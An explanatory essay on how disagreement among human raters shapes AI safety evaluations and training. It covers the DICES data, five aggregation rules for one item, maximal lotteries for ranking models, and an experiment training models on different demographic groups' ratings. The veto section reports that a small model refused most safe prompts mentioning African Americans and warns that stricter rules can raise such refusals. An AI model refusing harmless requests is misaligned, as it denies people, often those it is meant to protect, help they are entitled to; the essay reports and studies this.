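The smaller DICES set contained examples of all three kinds of disagreement. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This was an error that clearer instructions could prevent. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't specify whether such replies were acceptable, so its writers need to decide.

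Oesterling and colleagues compared the majority labels of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When groups differ in values like this, neither retraining nor clearer wording can settle whose view the evaluation should use.

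Much of the evidence that the method works comes from language models acting as raters. For five such models, the learned rules matched 71% to 83% of their labels on one dataset and 74% to 80% on another. On the second dataset, the rules built from combinations of concepts caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the models had called unsafe. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the method identified which instruction the model had followed, but real people's policies seldom differ so clearly. The researchers also edited texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly led to an "unsafe" label and checked whether the label changed, but again only with language models.

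Oesterling and colleagues checked that the distinctive rules of each group of human raters in DICES applied to conversations on which that group disagreed with others. But it is hard to tell how many of those rules arose by chance without a comparison with random groups of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that the line between unclear policy and differing values is blurry, and that their method can show what raters disagree about but not why. For example, a rater who objects when a chatbot changes the subject may be filling a gap in the policy, or may believe that a chatbot has a duty to contradict falsehoods.

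### Five ways to decide one item

Suppose the 100 raters of the joke all understood the task and gave sincere opinions, and that an answer counts as unsafe when more than half object. The table shows the result of each rule.

| Rule | Share "unsafe" | Verdict | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 40% | Safe | Each rater has an equal say, and the pool has the right mix |
| Population weights, minority 5% of the population | 32.5% | Safe | Each member of that population has an equal say |
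| Population weights, minority 45% | 52.5% | Unsafe | The same, for a different population |
| Equal weight per group | 55% | Unsafe | Groups have equal claims, whatever their size |
| Veto for the minority | 80% of the minority | Unsafe | The targets of a joke are the best judges of its harm |
| Disaggregated reporting | 30% and 80% | None | Whoever uses the results can decide |

Under the pooled majority, the minority can't change the verdict by itself. Even if all 20 of its members objected, the total objecting would be only 44%. Losing one vote is normal under majority rule, but if the same split recurs on every joke about this minority, its members will be outvoted on the items that affect them most.

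Weighting judgments by each group's share of the population still gives a small minority little influence. In this example, the verdict changes when the minority exceeds 40% of the population. The developer therefore has to decide whether the relevant population is a country, the chatbot's users or the people likely to see the joke.

Equal weighting protects small groups but gives each minority rater four times the influence of any other rater. If two of the 16 who objected had said "safe", the result would be 50%. With only two minority raters in the pool, each would have 40 times the influence of anyone else. That would be tokenism, because the developer could use two people's opinions to claim that the minority had an equal voice. The result also depends on how the auditor divides the raters into groups. If the other 80 raters formed four groups of 20, each with 30% objecting, equal weighting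 would give 40% and the joke would pass.

A veto makes most sense when an item clearly targets one group. Critics may object that this is essentialist because it assumes that members of a group share one outlook. Four of the 20 minority raters considered the joke safe, and the veto overrides them too. A developer can defend the veto without claiming that all members think alike, by arguing that the item is objectionable to most of the people exposed to the harm. Oesterling and colleagues likewise warn against using a group's inferred rules to predict what an individual will decide.

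Giving every group a veto would flag many answers by chance. Suppose 40% of the people in each of five groups would object to an answer, and the evaluation samples 20 people per group. A majority in at least one sample would object about 49% of the time, compared with about 2% for the pool of 100. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, which is similar to a veto. Because their rules can only make a verdict stricter, adding more would catch more harms but could also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Those refusals may affect the people the veto is supposed to protect. For example, a small model trained on Helpful and Harmless refused most safe prompts that mentioned African Americans.

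### Reporting the groups separately

Disaggregated results preserve the most information, but someone still has to decide whether the joke passes. Harvey and colleagues interviewed several researchers who believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for the next stage of their work.

Reporting results separately by group can also compromise privacy. If all 20 minority raters had objected, publishing "100%" would reveal the opinion of any minority rater known to have taken part. Reporting averages over many items reduces this risk. Some groups are also too small for reliable estimates. Prabhakaran and colleagues left groups with fewer than 50 raters out of their comparison, including a group of two Middle Eastern raters, so readers don't learn how people in those groups judged the items.

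The cost is considerable but not prohibitive. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000, or roughly $1.10 each time someone rated a response on five qualities. At that rate, having 100 people rate each of 200 responses would cost about $22,000, not counting platform fees or researchers' time.

The most practical objection is that separate results for each group don't provide a single score for comparing models. A developer can still report one by choosing an aggregation rule before collecting labels, then publishing the resulting score alongside the group results. Choosing the rule in advance matters because a developer who has seen the results can pick a rule that its model passes.

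A different rule may also leave the ranking of models unchanged. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports how often models' advice lost sight of the user's goal, as judged by two raters. The rates depended on whether both raters had to find the fault, either one was enough, or their average score decided. The order of the models hardly changed, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. But these raters agreed closely (kappa 0.76), and the order could change more if rater groups objected to different kinds of answer.

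### Maximal lotteries for rankings

When people rank models, the majority's preferences may not form a consistent order. Suppose a third of voters rank three models 1-2-3, a third rank them 2-3-1 and a third rank them 3-1-2. Two thirds then prefer model 1 to model 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how averaging people's preferences can produce such a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley-Terry ranking can't represent one, because it gives each model a single score.

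A maximal lottery instead gives each model a probability. Let M(i, j) be the share of comparisons that model i wins against model j minus the share it loses. The probabilities p must satisfy

p(1)M(1, j) + p(2)M(2, j) + p(3)M(3, j) ≥ 0 for every model j

A model drawn with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. In the cycle above, each model gets a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that a model that beats every other gets a probability of 1. Adding an exact copy of a model can change a Bradley-Terry ranking, but here it only splits that model's probability between the original and the copy.

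However, a maximal lottery can be very sensitive to who votes. In an example from *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, published in February 2026, 80% of English speakers prefer model 1 to each of the others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, also with majorities of 80%. If English speakers make up 51% of the voters, model 1 gets a probability of 100%. If they make up 49%, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%.

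A maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities either. Suppose 60% of a group of 80 voters prefer model A to model B, while 80% of a group of 20 voters prefer B. A wins 52% of all votes, so the lottery chooses A with probability 1, although only 20% of the smaller group prefer it.

The February paper therefore proposes robust lotteries, which choose probabilities that maximize the lowest win rate in any group. In this example, A would get 25% and B 75%, and neither group's win rate against any rival would fall below 42.5%. The larger group could reasonably object that it usually gets the model it likes less. The method also has a milder setting that considers only small changes in the groups' shares.

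On Arena's votes, grouped by prompt language, the standard maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. These figures don't describe a typical comparison, and they may reflect how well each model writes Polish or Chinese rather than differences in what speakers of those languages value.

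On HUMAINE, where the groups were ethnic, the robust method also raised the lowest group's win rate and slightly lowered the win rates of the groups that had done best. The paper tested this on votes it had not used to choose the probabilities, so the improvement isn't just a fit to noise. A robust lottery gives a set of strong models instead of a leaderboard, which suits a company that can offer several models. But a buyer who can use only one still has to decide which group's preferences matter most.

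### What happened when models learned from different groups

In the training experiment by Ali and colleagues, participants rated responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings). Each person rated five responses, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

Men rated responses 18% lower than women did for toxicity and 21% lower for stereotypical bias. Conservatives rated responses 27% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated responses 41% lower for helpfulness than those aged 18 to 30 did. Given the type of regression, these percentages are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the average score.

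Members of the same group often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from conflicting opinions rather than a single female view.

Besides the small difference in toxicity between models trained on women's and men's ratings, the experiment found differences in emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on one group's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness, and training on one group's emotional awareness ratings didn't significantly change toxicity.

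These results don't show that White raters produce better models. Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, and generous ratings may give a model less contrast to learn from. The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, may also rate responses more like the White and liberal participants did. Its agreement with human experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts may rate that way too.

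The aggregation rule mattered more than the group. The table shows how toxicity changed under each of the five rules that Ali and colleagues tried, compared with models that had no fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating per response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
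| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training on the majority rating did little better than training on one person's. With about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, many responses may not have had a clear majority. Unanimous ratings probably did poorly because there were too few of them. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, which left only about 260 for training. Training on yes-or-no ratings reduced toxicity less than training on the five-point scale (0.198 versus 0.242), though the yes-or-no version also left out all neutral ratings.

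Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results are a good reason to keep individual ratings or averages for training, at least for toxicity in responses about gender. But a model trained on everyone's ratings still gives the same kind of answer to everyone, and lower average toxicity doesn't mean the groups who objected most would now accept its answers.
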